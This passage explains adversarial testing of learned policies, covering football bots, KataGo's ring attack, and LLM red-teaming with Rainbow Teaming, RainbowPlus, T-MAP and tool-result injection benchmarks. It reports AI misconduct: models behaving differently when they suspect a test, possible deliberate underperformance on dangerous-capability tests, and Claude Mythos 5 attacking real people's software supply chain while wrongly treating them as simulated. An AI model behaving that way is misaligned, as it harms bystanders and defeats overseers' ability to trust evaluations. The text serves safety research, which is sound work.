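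MADRID needs a reference policy because some football positions are hopeless for any team. A chatbot can always decline a harmful request, so the best possible reply is always harmless, and the regret is the harm in the target's reply. Rainbow Teaming therefore doesn't need a reference policy when it tests safety. Samvelyan and colleagues link Rainbow Teaming to regret differently, arguing that a high score implies that some other prompt would have drawn a less harmful reply. That argument is looser, because regret compares two policies in one scenario, not two prompts given to one policy.

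When the same program searches for trivia questions that a model gets wrong, it uses a larger model as the reference policy. A question may have no clear answer, so the program puts it to both models and counts it as a success only if the judge finds the question factual and the larger model's answer better. When asked for the name of the ship in *Moby-Dick*, for example, the small Llama 2 model answered "USS Enterprise" and the large one "Pequod". Like MADRID, this version misses any mistake that the tested model shares with its reference.

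### Why the judge compares replies

Samvelyan and colleagues had a judge model compare replies for harmfulness instead of scoring each one, although scoring would have been closer to how MADRID works. They chose comparisons because earlier research had found that language models agree with people more often when comparing two answers than when grading one. A score also has a maximum, and once a prompt reaches it, the search can no longer recognise a better one.

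They tested the alternative with Llama Guard, a model built to classify text as safe or unsafe, using the probability it assigned to "unsafe" as the score. This version of the search had a higher success rate than the standard version when Llama Guard judged the final archive, but a lower rate when OpenAI's GPT-4 judged it. The search had become tuned to producing replies that Llama Guard in particular rated unsafe. The scores also soon reached their maximum, after which the archive hardly changed.

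When a judge model compares two replies, it may favour the first, so the program swaps their order and takes a majority vote. A comparison also produces a winner even when both replies are harmless, so the researchers needed separate classifiers to count the successes.

### Results on the models of 2024

After 2,000 iterations, GPT-4 judged that about 92% of the 100 archived prompts drew unsafe replies from Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, and 98% from Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. These models were small even then, but the rate was also at least 90% for the largest Llama 2 model. These figures can't be applied to the models of late 2026.

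A typical run tried about 32,000 rewrites for 100 cells, so some prompts could have stayed in the archive because of one unusually bad reply. Samvelyan and colleagues collected four new replies from the models to each archived prompt and counted the prompt as successful if Llama Guard marked any of the four as unsafe. This rule is generous because a prompt that works half the time would pass about 94% of the time. The table shows each model's results on its own archive and on the other models' archives.

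| Prompts found on | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Vicuna 7B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 95% | 57% | 64% | 67% | 48% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36% | 90% | 82% | 75% | 66% |
| Mistral 7B | 1% | 10% | 96% | 65% | 12% |
| Vicuna 7B | 3% | 16% | 93% | 93% | 41% |

On average, prompts worked about half as often on other models as on the one they came from. They usually transferred better from safer models to less safe ones than the other way round. Vicuna's prompts worked on Llama 2's chat model only 3% of the time, even though Vicuna is based on Llama 2, compared with 93% on Mistral. A prompt that works on Mistral may therefore show only that Mistral had weak defences. If it also works on Llama 3 and GPT-4o, that suggests a weakness that several developers failed to fix.

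A model's defences also depend on its system prompt, the instructions a developer places before the conversation. With an older Llama 2 system prompt that stressed safety, the search's success rate fell from 92% to 51%. Meta had dropped that prompt because it made the model refuse too many harmless questions.

### Training on the prompts

Samvelyan and colleagues also used the prompts as training data. They ran the search 15 times against Llama 2 7B, producing 15 archives with 1,500 prompts in total. They trained the model to refuse the prompts from 12 archives and tested it on the 300 prompts from the other three. The attack success rate on the test prompts fell from 92% to 0.3%.

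They then ran the whole search again on the trained model. The new search had a success rate of 39%, still a large improvement on 92%. The 300 test prompts were new to the model, but the earlier search had adapted them to the model's old weaknesses. The new search could target whatever weaknesses remained, so 39% is the better guide to how the trained model would cope with a determined attacker.

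The training examples were all refusals, so the model could have improved just by becoming less helpful. Its scores on general tests fell only slightly, from 22.4% to 21.9% in school mathematics and from 41.2% to 40.5% in general knowledge, and its helpfulness rating fell from 0.518 to 0.513. Samvelyan reports that Rainbow Teaming has also helped evaluate and improve the safety of Meta's Llama 3 models.

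### When the judge is wrong

A search for adversarial football scenarios can rely on the game to count goals correctly, but whether a language model's reply is harmful is a matter of judgement. A search that keeps the replies a judge rates as worst will therefore also keep some that the judge rated wrongly.

Samvelyan and colleagues checked their classifiers on 100 replies. Four of the researchers labelled the replies, and pairs of them agreed 83% of the time on average. GPT-4 agreed with the researchers 81% of the time and Llama Guard 78%, nearly as often as the researchers agreed with each other. But the researchers were not very consistent, because they marked 70% of the replies as unsafe, and two people who each marked 70% as unsafe at random would agree 58% of the time.

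In a second experiment, the program searched for prompts that made models help with cyberattacks or write insecure code. This time it used the same kind of automatic judge both to choose prompts and to count successes. The judge rated all 100 prompts in every archive as successful. Human experts agreed on 94% and 92% of the prompts for two of the models, but only 80% for the other two.

The choice of judge can matter much more than that. In another test, the program wrote 1,000 prompts aimed at 100 specific harmful behaviours. Llama Guard counted 66 of them as successful, while the benchmark's own classifier counted eight. Both classifiers ranked Rainbow Teaming above PAIR, an older method that improves one prompt at a time, so the ranking seems to depend less on the judge than the success rates do.

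Researchers have since used the search to test graders. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (2026) examines models that score the steps of a worked mathematics solution. The search edits a solution, checks the final answer, and keeps the edits that cause the largest unjustified increases in score. Some edits repeat a wrong answer as if repetition were evidence, and others state a wrong conclusion in authoritative language. The archive has only 25 cells, for five kinds of edit at five strengths, so it can reveal some ways to fool a grader but can't rule out others. The test is possible because the final answer to a mathematics problem is either right or wrong.

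### Later searches for harmful replies

*RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) went back to numerical scores. Its program keeps every prompt that scores above 0.6 instead of one prompt per cell. Scoring each reply separately is also faster than comparing it with every stored reply. Against Ministral 8B, the program collected an average of 10,418 prompts, compared with 100 for Rainbow Teaming. Using only the highest-scoring prompt from each cell, it reached a success rate of 95.55% on one set of starting prompts, while Rainbow Teaming reached 54.36%.

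The 10,418 prompts fall into the same cells as before, roughly 100 to a cell, so they do not represent 10,418 different weaknesses. The higher success rate may also be inflated. The search used a small version of Llama Guard 3 to score replies, and Dang and colleagues used a larger version to count successes. If the two versions share errors, a search that exploits those errors will look better than it is, as happened in the earlier experiment with Llama Guard scores.

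*Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) replaces the archive's fixed grid with groups of prompts that have similar text. The tester doesn't have to choose categories in advance, and the grouping still keeps one effective family of prompts from taking over the search.

*Manifold of Failure* (Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) uses a finer grid of 625 cells, which sorts prompts by how indirect they are and how much authority the writer claims. Two judge models rate the harm in each reply from 0 to 1, and a cell counts as vulnerable if its rating is above 0.5. The search found 370 vulnerable cells for Llama 3 8B, 146 for GPT-OSS-20B and none for GPT-5-Mini.

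The result for GPT-5-Mini depends heavily on that cutoff. Its highest rating was exactly 0.50 in this search, in two others and in random sampling. The model may have a real limit there, or the judges may give about 0.5 to a typical refusal. Because the cells averaged 0.47 and none exceeded 0.50, at least 40% of them would have counted as vulnerable with a cutoff of 0.45.

GPT-5-Mini did much worse when it could act. *T-MAP* (2026) searches for prompts that make an agent carry out harmful tasks with tools such as email, a web browser or a file system. It counts a full success only if the agent completes the task. After each attempt, a language model works out why the attempt succeeded or failed, and the program records which tool calls worked after which others. T-MAP uses both to write the next prompt.

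The archive has 64 cells, again arranged by kind of risk and style of attack. With GPT-5-Mini as the agent, the final prompts got the agent to complete the full harmful task in 57.8% of cells on average, compared with 32.5% for a search modelled on Rainbow Teaming. When a language model wrote the prompts in a single attempt, without search, the agent refused 87.8% of them. These results don't contradict the empty map from Munshi and colleagues, because the judges and tasks were different, but the contrast shows that a model can look safe in conversation and still do harm when it has tools.

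### Changing what the tools return

Testers can also change the agent's surroundings instead of the user's request, which is closer to moving the players on a pitch. *Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) contains 580 office and customer-service tasks, 182 of which include a deliberate problem in what a tool returns. The tool may report an error, leave out data, bury the answer in a long response, offer several possible matches or include text meant to give the agent new instructions. The best of six models handled 74.8% of all the tasks correctly. The stronger models failed mostly by leaving out a necessary tool call.

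These problems come from a fixed list, not from a search for each agent's weak spots. A judge model graded the results and agreed with people in 56 of 60 sampled cases. Agreement was higher than for harmful replies, perhaps because each task has one correct sequence of tool calls. With only 60 cases, the true agreement rate could plausibly be as low as 84%.

Changing the set of tools causes different failures. In *The World Won't Stay Still* (2026), agents given a summary of work done with an earlier set often overlooked newly added tools. When a tool had been removed, some agents kept calling it despite the errors.

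Language models can also write the test tasks. Yadav (2026), in *Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions*, treats the resulting set of tests as an archive and asks whether it would reveal that someone had broken the agent. In one experiment, Yadav removed an airline agent's tool for cancelling reservations. The agent then failed all three tasks that needed the tool and that it had previously passed. Yet its total rose from 25 to 27 passes out of 50, because it happened to do better on other tasks.

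Three tasks out of 50 can lower the pass rate by at most six percentage points, and ordinary variation between runs can easily hide a drop that small. Yadav therefore recommends scoring each part of the archive separately. Even then, single runs are unreliable. When Yadav ran both agents three times on each of the seven tasks that involved the missing tool, the intact agent passed only three of its 21 attempts, all on one task, and the broken agent passed none.

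A factual check can also miss a failure that a judge model catches. Yadav made a retail agent transfer every customer to a human. A check of the final database showed no drop in the pass rate, because in some tasks the correct outcome was to leave the database unchanged. A judge model that read the conversations passed 20 percentage points fewer of them.

### Models that suspect a test

TiZero's inputs describe the pitch and the players, and its training gave it no incentive to play differently in a test. Recent language models, however, often reason about whether a situation is real.

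A model can suspect that it is being tested without acting on the suspicion. The AI company Anthropic examined the internal activity of its model Claude Mythos 5.2 during tests for signs that it was acting on such suspicions. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company found awareness of a test appeared to shape a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much.

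A language model may behave unusually well when it detects signs of a test, and a search will then find too few failures. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* describes another concern from Anthropic's 2026 risk report, that a model might deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities.

But a model may also behave worse because it thinks nobody can get hurt. In a July 2026 security test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, the earlier model Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack the software supply chain of real people unconnected to the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations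 where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating a failure as important evidence of a fault even if the model wrote that the setting was only a simulation. Good behaviour is harder to interpret when a model suspects a test, because it may not continue once the model believes the situation is real.

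## Does training on the failures found make a policy reliable?

When a search finds a failure, the obvious fix is to train the policy on it. The games company Electronic Arts did this with a learned football goalkeeper and published the goalkeeper's performance after each round of retraining.

### Repairing a goalkeeper

*Human-Like Goalkeeping in a Realistic Football Simulation* (Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues, 2025) describes a goalkeeper for the commercial game EA SPORTS FC 25. The learned policy decides only where the goalkeeper moves and how fast, while hand-written code handles the save. The researchers trained the policy on practice situations they designed with a professional goalkeeper, because a goalkeeper has little to do in a full match. In a separate test of 2,000 shots, the trained goalkeeper succeeded 73.5% of the time, compared with 65.6% for the game's hand-written goalkeeper.

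Professional goalkeepers and playtesters then looked for situations that the policy handled badly. Sestini and colleagues picked three especially hard ones and repaired the policy's handling of each in turn. Each time, they trained a new network for 200,000 steps, a third as long as the original training. Half of each training batch came from fresh attempts at the failed scenario and the other half from stored experience of all the earlier training, so that the network could relearn its old skills at the same time.

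The table shows success rates over 500 attempts. The first row covers the last and most varied phase of the original training.

| Tested on | Before repair | After repair 1 | After repair 2 | After repair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original training | 90.0% | 88.0% | 88.4% | 88.6% |
| Failed scenario 1 | 28.4% | 77.6% | 70.4% | 69.0% |
| Failed scenario 2 | 13.8% | 0.1% | 60.4% | 49.2% |
| Failed scenario 3 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 14.0% |
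| Average | 33.0% | 41.4% | 54.8% | 55.2% |

Each repair improved the goalkeeper in the scenario it targeted. The improvement was smallest in scenario 3, but the researchers think 14% is close to the best any goalkeeper could do there. The repairs also made the goalkeeper worse in other scenarios. The first nearly eliminated its few successes in scenario 2, which the goalkeeper had not yet trained on. The third gained 14 points in scenario 3 but lost 11 in scenario 2, so the average hardly changed.

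Sestini and colleagues consider these losses acceptable because the average kept rising. But that average gives each failed scenario as much weight as the whole last phase of training, and they would not count equally in a real match. The small drop in the first row is within the normal variation between runs, so the repairs probably did little harm to ordinary play.

Each repair was tested on the same scenario used to train it, so the table doesn't show whether the goalkeeper also improved in situations similar to those where it had failed. In a slightly harder test, Azad and colleagues trained their football team on a mirror image of a position where it had failed, and its play in the original position improved.

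The studio keeps a list of 344 test situations and runs all of them after each retraining. Whenever somebody finds a new failure, the team adds a test for it. The tests catch known failures that return, but they can't reveal new ones.

Players will find some of those weaknesses after release. An earlier game in the series had 21 million weekly users at its peak, and anyone who discovers a sure way to score can use it in every match. Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Game AI with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, report that they can retrain the goalkeeper against such an exploit in two to four hours. They also warn of diminishing returns, because each further repair raises the risk of catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones. Repairs are also hard to check. Fuchs and colleagues found with their ice hockey goalkeeper that an old attacker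 may fail against the new version even though the weakness remains.

A studio can accept this cycle of exploits and repairs because a failure only leads to an annoying goal. The best evidence about policies that must withstand determined attackers comes from the board game Go.

### Beating a superhuman Go program

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points. A player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned through self-play. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search plays out possible continuations before each move. Researchers measure search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines per move. About 64 visits are enough to make a recent version of KataGo superhuman.

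Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained attackers against a frozen KataGo, as Gleave and colleagues had done with simulated robots. These attackers also search ahead. When a normal Go program searches, it picks the opponent's moves the same way it picks its own. The attacker instead runs KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The attacker started with random play and would have lost every game against the full program, so Wang and colleagues trained it against early versions of KataGo first, then later ones, then later ones with more search.

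The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the compute KataGo had used. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the attacker was ahead at that moment under the scoring rules in use.

Wang and colleagues fixed this fault with a hand-written rule that stops KataGo from passing until a pass can no longer change the result. The attacker then lost all 1,000 games against the patched program. The patch weakened KataGo little, if at all, as the patched version won 456 of 1,000 games against the unpatched one when neither used search.

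They then trained a new attacker against the patched program, and it found a more serious weakness. The attacker lets KataGo surround a small group of the attacker's stones, so that KataGo's stones form a large ring. It then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game and often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

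Search did not prevent the attack from working. The attacker won 97.3% of games against the unpatched KataGo when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, far more than KataGo needs to beat any human in normal play. At ten million visits, which would take over an hour per move on a good home computer, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. Training the attacker took about 14% as much compute as training KataGo.

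The attacker plays Go poorly and loses to amateurs. It beats KataGo only because it has learned this one trick, which people can learn too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The researcher even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would normally make a professional almost certain to win.

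### Three attempts at a defence

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's practice games from positions where the attack was under way, a share that later grew to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, a new KataGo network lost none of its 50 games against the original attacker, even when its search was limited to 32 visits per move.

The repair looked successful only until Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against the repaired networks. After they extended its training by about half, the attacker won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings but in a slightly different way.

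In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested Wu's defence further, along with two others. They wanted a program that would not make blunders a human would avoid, and that an attacker trained with little compute could not reliably beat.

The second defence ran for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo trained until it stopped improving against the latest attacker, and then the attacker trained to beat the new KataGo. KataGo played 18% of its games against the attacker and the rest against itself, so that it would stay good at normal Go.

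KataGo used a convolutional network, which mainly combines information from neighbouring points on the board. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local way of judging whether a group is safe, which might fail for a large ring. Tseng and colleagues' third defence was therefore to train a Go program with a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant points directly. They estimate that it plays at the level of top humans with 32,768 visits.

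The table shows how newly trained attackers did against each defence. The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary on the website of FAR.AI, the research institute where several of the team worked.

| Defence | New attack | Defender's visits | Attacker wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack positions, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Attack positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
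| Attack positions, December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| Attack positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

Attackers beat every defence, but the table also shows some progress. The separately trained attacker, which had never played the earlier rounds' defenders, won almost no games when the final defender searched more. By contrast, the original attacker had quickly learned to beat the undefended KataGo at high search too. At low search, however, the nine rounds gave little protection. The separately trained attacker was winning over 60% of games at 256 visits after 500 days of computing on one graphics chip, sooner than the original attacker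 had learned to beat the undefended program.

The vision transformer trained only on its own games, so it could not have copied the fault from KataGo, yet it also misjudged rings. Even the original attacker, which had trained only against KataGo, beat it in 2.5% of games at 512 visits. The weakness therefore does not require a convolutional network. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that plays only copies of itself has little incentive to explore positions that both sides misjudge in the same way.

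### What the attacks cost

Training the attackers took much less compute than training their targets. The gift attack used 6% as much as the network it beat. Further training, using 8% as much compute as the defence, raised the original attacker's win rate against a position-trained KataGo from zero to 92%. The attacker from the last of the nine rounds used 26% as much compute as the final defender, and the separately trained attacker used less than 5%.

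These percentages make repair seem to need more compute than it did. The defender's total must include KataGo's original training, because within the nine rounds the attackers used 18 times as much compute as the defenders. Learning to resist a particular attack took little compute compared with finding the next one. Tseng and colleagues think a program might become fully robust if it trained on enough different attacks, so they recommend looking for faster ways to generate them.

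But an attacker needs only one weakness that the defender missed. After nine rounds in which the defender could learn, the researchers needed only one more successful training run to beat it.

### Why slight variants got through

In the nine-round experiment, each new defender usually beat the attacker it had trained against and all earlier attackers, provided it used at least 16 visits. Each new attacker likewise usually beat the defender it had trained against and all earlier defenders. Both sides therefore kept improving and, unlike the football goalkeeper, forgot little. This may be because the defenders' training data included games from every earlier round.

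The attackers' rings differed in size, position and, above all, the shape of the stones inside them. These differences are minor to a person, and anyone who understands the danger can defend against all the rings in much the same way. The defenders' networks apparently did not learn a concept of a ring general enough to cover these variants.

Wu explained the difficulty in a comment on *Beyond the Board*. Fights that involve a ring vary in many ways, including the size of the ring, whether its stones connect solidly, whether the group inside is alive, and how many empty points each group has left. Wu lists about ten such factors. Even if each had only two possible values, there would be 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and several factors have more than two. An attacker stops exploring once it has found one or two combinations that work. The defender then trains on those, which leaves most of the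 others unaddressed.

Ordinary fights vary as much as those involving rings, which are groups of stones that loop back on themselves. But ordinary fights come up constantly in self-play, which gives the network enough examples to learn from. Rings seldom come up, so the network applies rules of thumb that suit ordinary groups. One is a rule for telling whether an enclosed empty point, called an eye, will keep a group alive, and it can give the wrong answer for a ring.

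The gift attack exploits a different fault. KataGo lets the attacker capture two stones, which would normally be harmless because KataGo could capture one in return. But the attacker arranges the stones so that this recapture would repeat an earlier position of the whole board, which the rules of Go forbid. One of the attacker's dead groups then comes back to life.

KataGo's network had the information it needed, since its input includes the forbidden moves, but Wu found that its predictions in these positions did not change at all when the repetition rule changed. The rule makes no difference in more than 99.9% of positions, and similar shapes in normal games are harmless, so the network seems to have learned to ignore the rule. Search corrects this mistake more easily than a misjudged ring because the mistake becomes clear within two or three moves. This is consistent with the results,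 in which more search weakened the gift attack more than the ring attacks.

Wang and colleagues' passing rule covers every situation in which KataGo may pass, so an attacker could not get round it by arranging the stones differently. Nobody has a comparable rule for judging rings of stones. Training on examples is only a substitute, and it has had trouble with variants of the attack.

### Where Go programs stand now

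Later work on Go has produced better networks but no general solution. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, built a network that alternates between convolutional and transformer layers. They trained it and a purely convolutional network on a million games between strong human players. The mixed network played better and cut the measured probability of a successful ring attack from 70.4% to 23.9%.

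That is a large improvement, but it was measured on 24 existing games supplied by Wang and colleagues. The attacks in those games targeted KataGo, so the test resembles playing the original attacker against a repaired KataGo, which also did well. The comparison with the convolutional network is still useful because both networks faced the same positions. Measuring how robust the mixed network is would require training an attacker against it.

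KataGo has since gained a new network that is also based on transformers. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here*, an undated notice from a company that sells game analysis, reports that the new network misreads complicated fights less often. The notice gives no results for rings, and no one seems to have published a new attack on KataGo's transformer networks. Tseng and colleagues' experiment is a good reason not to assume that the new design has removed the fault.

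In Go Magic's undated interview *David Wu on Building KataGo*, Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong, thanks to the added examples. But he calls the underlying problem "still unsolved", because some combination of a large enough ring and unusual surroundings will still fool the network. Humans, by contrast, usually understand the idea after a few examples.

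In July 2026, the world's top-ranked Go player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo by two games to one. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) calls this the first official series win by a human over KataGo under the match's conditions, which included a two-stone head start worth about 18 points. Before the match, Shin said that "humans simply cannot beat AI in an even game" (Son, *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*). He planned to avoid fights and protect his lead, and he won the deciding game by 11.5 points playing that way.

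This result concerns KataGo's general strength, not its weakness to the ring attack. The best human player, after months of preparation, needed two extra stones to win by playing well. A much weaker player who knew the ring attack could beat the 2022 version of KataGo after giving it nine extra stones. The two results involve different programs, so they can't show how much the repairs have helped, but they do show that a policy's usual strength may reveal little about its worst weaknesses.

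### Putting the adversary inside training

Repairs come late, after a policy has already learned habits that may be hard to change. An alternative is to have an adversary choose difficult situations throughout training. Dennis and colleagues, who used regret to generate mazes, gave this a theoretical basis. The aim is a policy that satisfies

π* = arg min_π max_θ regret(π, θ)

where θ stands for everything the adversary may vary. The adversary looks for the scenario with the highest regret, and the policy learns to make that highest regret as low as possible. If both sides reach a point where neither can improve, no other policy has a smaller worst-case regret.

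MAESTRO, which Samvelyan and others introduced in 2023, applies this idea to two-player games, where the adversary has to choose an opponent as well as an environment. Samvelyan describes it as choosing the two together. An invented football example shows why this matters. Suppose a policy has the following regret against two opponents from two starting positions:

| | Slow dribbler | Fast passer |
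|---|---|---|
| Crowded midfield | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Open wing | 0.9 | 0.0 |

The crowded midfield has a higher average regret than the open wing, 0.50 against 0.45, and the slow dribbler is the harder opponent on average. A program that chose the position and the opponent separately would therefore train the policy against a slow dribbler in a crowded midfield, where the regret is 0.5, and miss the slow dribbler on the open wing, where it is 0.9.

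MAESTRO keeps earlier versions of the policy as opponents and stores a separate set of high-regret environments for each. It trains the policy mostly on the pairs of opponent and environment that seem hardest. Its policies did better than those from methods that chose environments and opponents separately, both in a game of laser tag in mazes and in a car-racing game. This was also true in mazes and on racetracks that the policies had not seen in training.

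MAESTRO's good record against rival methods is evidence of better generalization, but it doesn't show that the policy can resist an attacker. KataGo also had an excellent record against other programs, and it still lost to adversarial attacks. Wang and colleagues note that idealized versions of self-play provably lead to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but real training stops long before that and covers only the positions and opponents that come up. MAESTRO's opponents are earlier versions of the policy itself, so if all of them play conventionally, it cannot choose an opponent that lies on the ground or builds strange rings of stones.

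The method also depends on estimates of regret. MAESTRO and related methods calculate them from the policy's own results, for example by comparing its best result so far with the result now expected of it. *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) found that such estimates correlated with how often the policy succeeded, not with its actual regret, so policies spent much of their training on environments they had already mastered.

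Rutherford and colleagues propose choosing environments by p(1 − p), where p is the policy's success rate. This score peaks at 0.25 when the policy succeeds half the time, falls to about 0.05 at a success rate of 95%, and is 0 when the policy always succeeds or always fails. Policies trained this way did better than those trained with the usual regret estimates in several tests where each attempt either succeeds or fails.

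Their score is good for learning but would be poor for finding the worst failures. EA's third scenario, in which the goalkeeper never succeeded at first, would score 0 and drop out of training. The criticism doesn't apply directly to MADRID, which runs separate reference policies instead of estimating regret from the target's own training results.

Tseng and colleagues suggest further ways to vary training. A program could maintain a population of players with different strategies, as some successful systems for other games do, or it could keep learning after release so that an attacker no longer faces a fixed target. Continued learning would make an attack harder to prepare, but the policy in use would no longer be the one its developers had tested.

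### When a repair carries over

Training on the failures found by Q-DEG and Rainbow Teaming also gave mixed results. The improvements from Q-DEG carried over to other difficult scenes more for some robot policies than for others, and a new search could still find weaknesses after training with Rainbow Teaming.

In these football and Go cases, training on the failures found reliably fixed those failures and sometimes fixed similar ones. A football bot that learns to look for free teammates in one position can also do so in the mirror image of that position. But a goalkeeper bot that learns to handle one kind of attack may lose the movements that worked against another. The Go networks learned to handle the rings of stones they had seen without learning what those rings had in common. Training helped least against an adversary that could adapt to the retrained policy.

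Developers of language models can also try to teach the reasons for good behaviour instead of supplying more examples of it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., May 2026) compared these approaches on older versions of Anthropic's model Claude. One test placed the model in fictional ethical dilemmas in which it might misbehave. Training it directly on similar cases improved its score on that test, but not its results in separate audits of its behaviour.

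Training that looked less like the test worked better. Training the model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas reduced its misbehaviour on the test to about zero, even though the training never put the model itself in a dilemma. Training on documents that explain how Claude should behave and why, and on stories about AI systems behaving well, also helped. This is encouraging because the improvement carried over to situations quite different from the training examples. But the test was a fixed set of dilemmas, just as the 24 Go games were a fixed set of attacks, and a search aimed at the retrained model could still find other dilemmas that it handles badly.

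## Can a search for failures say how often a policy fails?

Before anyone uses a repaired policy, they need to know how often it will still fail. This can't be estimated from an archive of failures, because the search selected for scenarios where the policy does badly. In about 90% of the positions in MADRID's archive, a weaker policy seemed to do better than TiZero, but this doesn't show how often TiZero plays badly in a match. Two teams could have identical archives even if one meets such positions in every match and the other in one match out of a thousand.

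The number of failures in an archive is also a poor guide to how often a policy fails, because it depends on how long the search ran and on the rule for treating two failures as different. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes a set of 52 driving scenarios of which only four were distinct. The other 48 differed only in objects that didn't affect how the car should drive.

Driving software can fail far more often in prepared tests than in ordinary driving. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the open-source driving software Autoware in a set of prepared situations. When a pedestrian crossed the road away from a crosswalk, the car hit them in 79% of cases. The paper estimates that the same software would crash about once every 330 miles in ordinary city traffic.

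### Random testing

The simplest way to measure a failure rate is to draw scenarios as they occur in use and count the failures. If a policy fails with probability p, its chance of passing n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−pn), which falls to 5% when pn is about 3. So after n trials without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. A thousand trials without a failure, for example, show only that the rate is probably below 0.3%.

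In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) imagine a car company that thinks one accident outweighs 100 million miles of faultless driving. To show that its cars have fewer than one accident per 100 million miles, the company would have to drive them about 300 million miles without an accident. If it then retrained the policy, it would, strictly speaking, have to start again.

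Measuring a failure rate takes even more trials than showing that it is low. A tester needs about 100 failures to get the typical error down to 10% of the rate. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) gives the example of a policy for the Go2, a four-legged robot, that fails 3.6 times in 10,000 runs. Seeing one failure takes about 2,800 runs on average, so seeing 100 takes about 280,000. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) estimates that an event with a probability of one in a billion would require about 100 billion runs.

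### Learning from weaker versions of the agent

Uesato and colleagues tested a method meant to both find failures and measure how often they happen. They used two simulated tasks. In one, an agent drives a car around a different track in each scenario and fails if it hits a wall. In the other, a humanoid robot starts each scenario in a different pose and has to stay standing. The typical driving agent failed about once in 1,000 episodes, and the typical humanoid once in 110,000.

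Uesato and colleagues use a neural network to predict how likely the agent is to fail from a given start. The finished humanoid fails too rarely to provide the training data, with only about three failures expected in 300,000 episodes, slightly more than its whole training. They therefore trained the network on records from the agent's own training, when earlier versions failed more often. The network also receives the stage of training and the amount of random noise in the agent's actions, so that it can account for the finished agent being more reliable.

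A search only needs the predictor to rank the starts correctly, so the probabilities themselves don't have to be accurate. If the predictor makes all of them ten times too high, the starts stay in the same order.

To look for a failure, the program draws 1,000 tracks or 10,000 poses at random, runs the agent only on the one with the highest predicted probability of failure, and repeats this until the agent fails. Ranking the tracks or poses is quick compared with simulating an episode. The table shows the average number of episodes needed to reach a first failure, for the median of five agents.

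| Task | Random testing | With the predictor | Median reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |

For the humanoid, the expected time to a first failure fell from 77 hours to six minutes. Training the predictor took another 70 minutes, so the whole process was about 61 times faster. For driving, it was 27 times faster.

Uesato and colleagues also replayed the starts from which the humanoid had failed in training. This typically found a failure within about 10,000 episodes, but it found none for one of the five agents, which had learned to handle all of those starts but still failed from others.

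### Correcting for the choice of scenarios

A tester who picks hard starts will see the policy fail more often than it would in use. Importance sampling, a standard statistical method, corrects for this by giving less weight to failures from starts that the tester picked more often than they occur in use.

Let P(x) be the probability of start x in use, and f(x) the probability that the agent fails from it. The failure rate is

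p = Σ P(x) · f(x)

Suppose the tester draws starts with different probabilities, Q(x). Multiplying and dividing by Q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

p = Σ Q(x) · [P(x) / Q(x)] · f(x)

The failure rate is therefore also an average over the tester's own starts, as long as each failure counts P(x)/Q(x) times. This ratio is the weight, W. After n trials, the estimate is

p̂ = (W₁C₁ + W₂C₂ + … + WₙCₙ) / n

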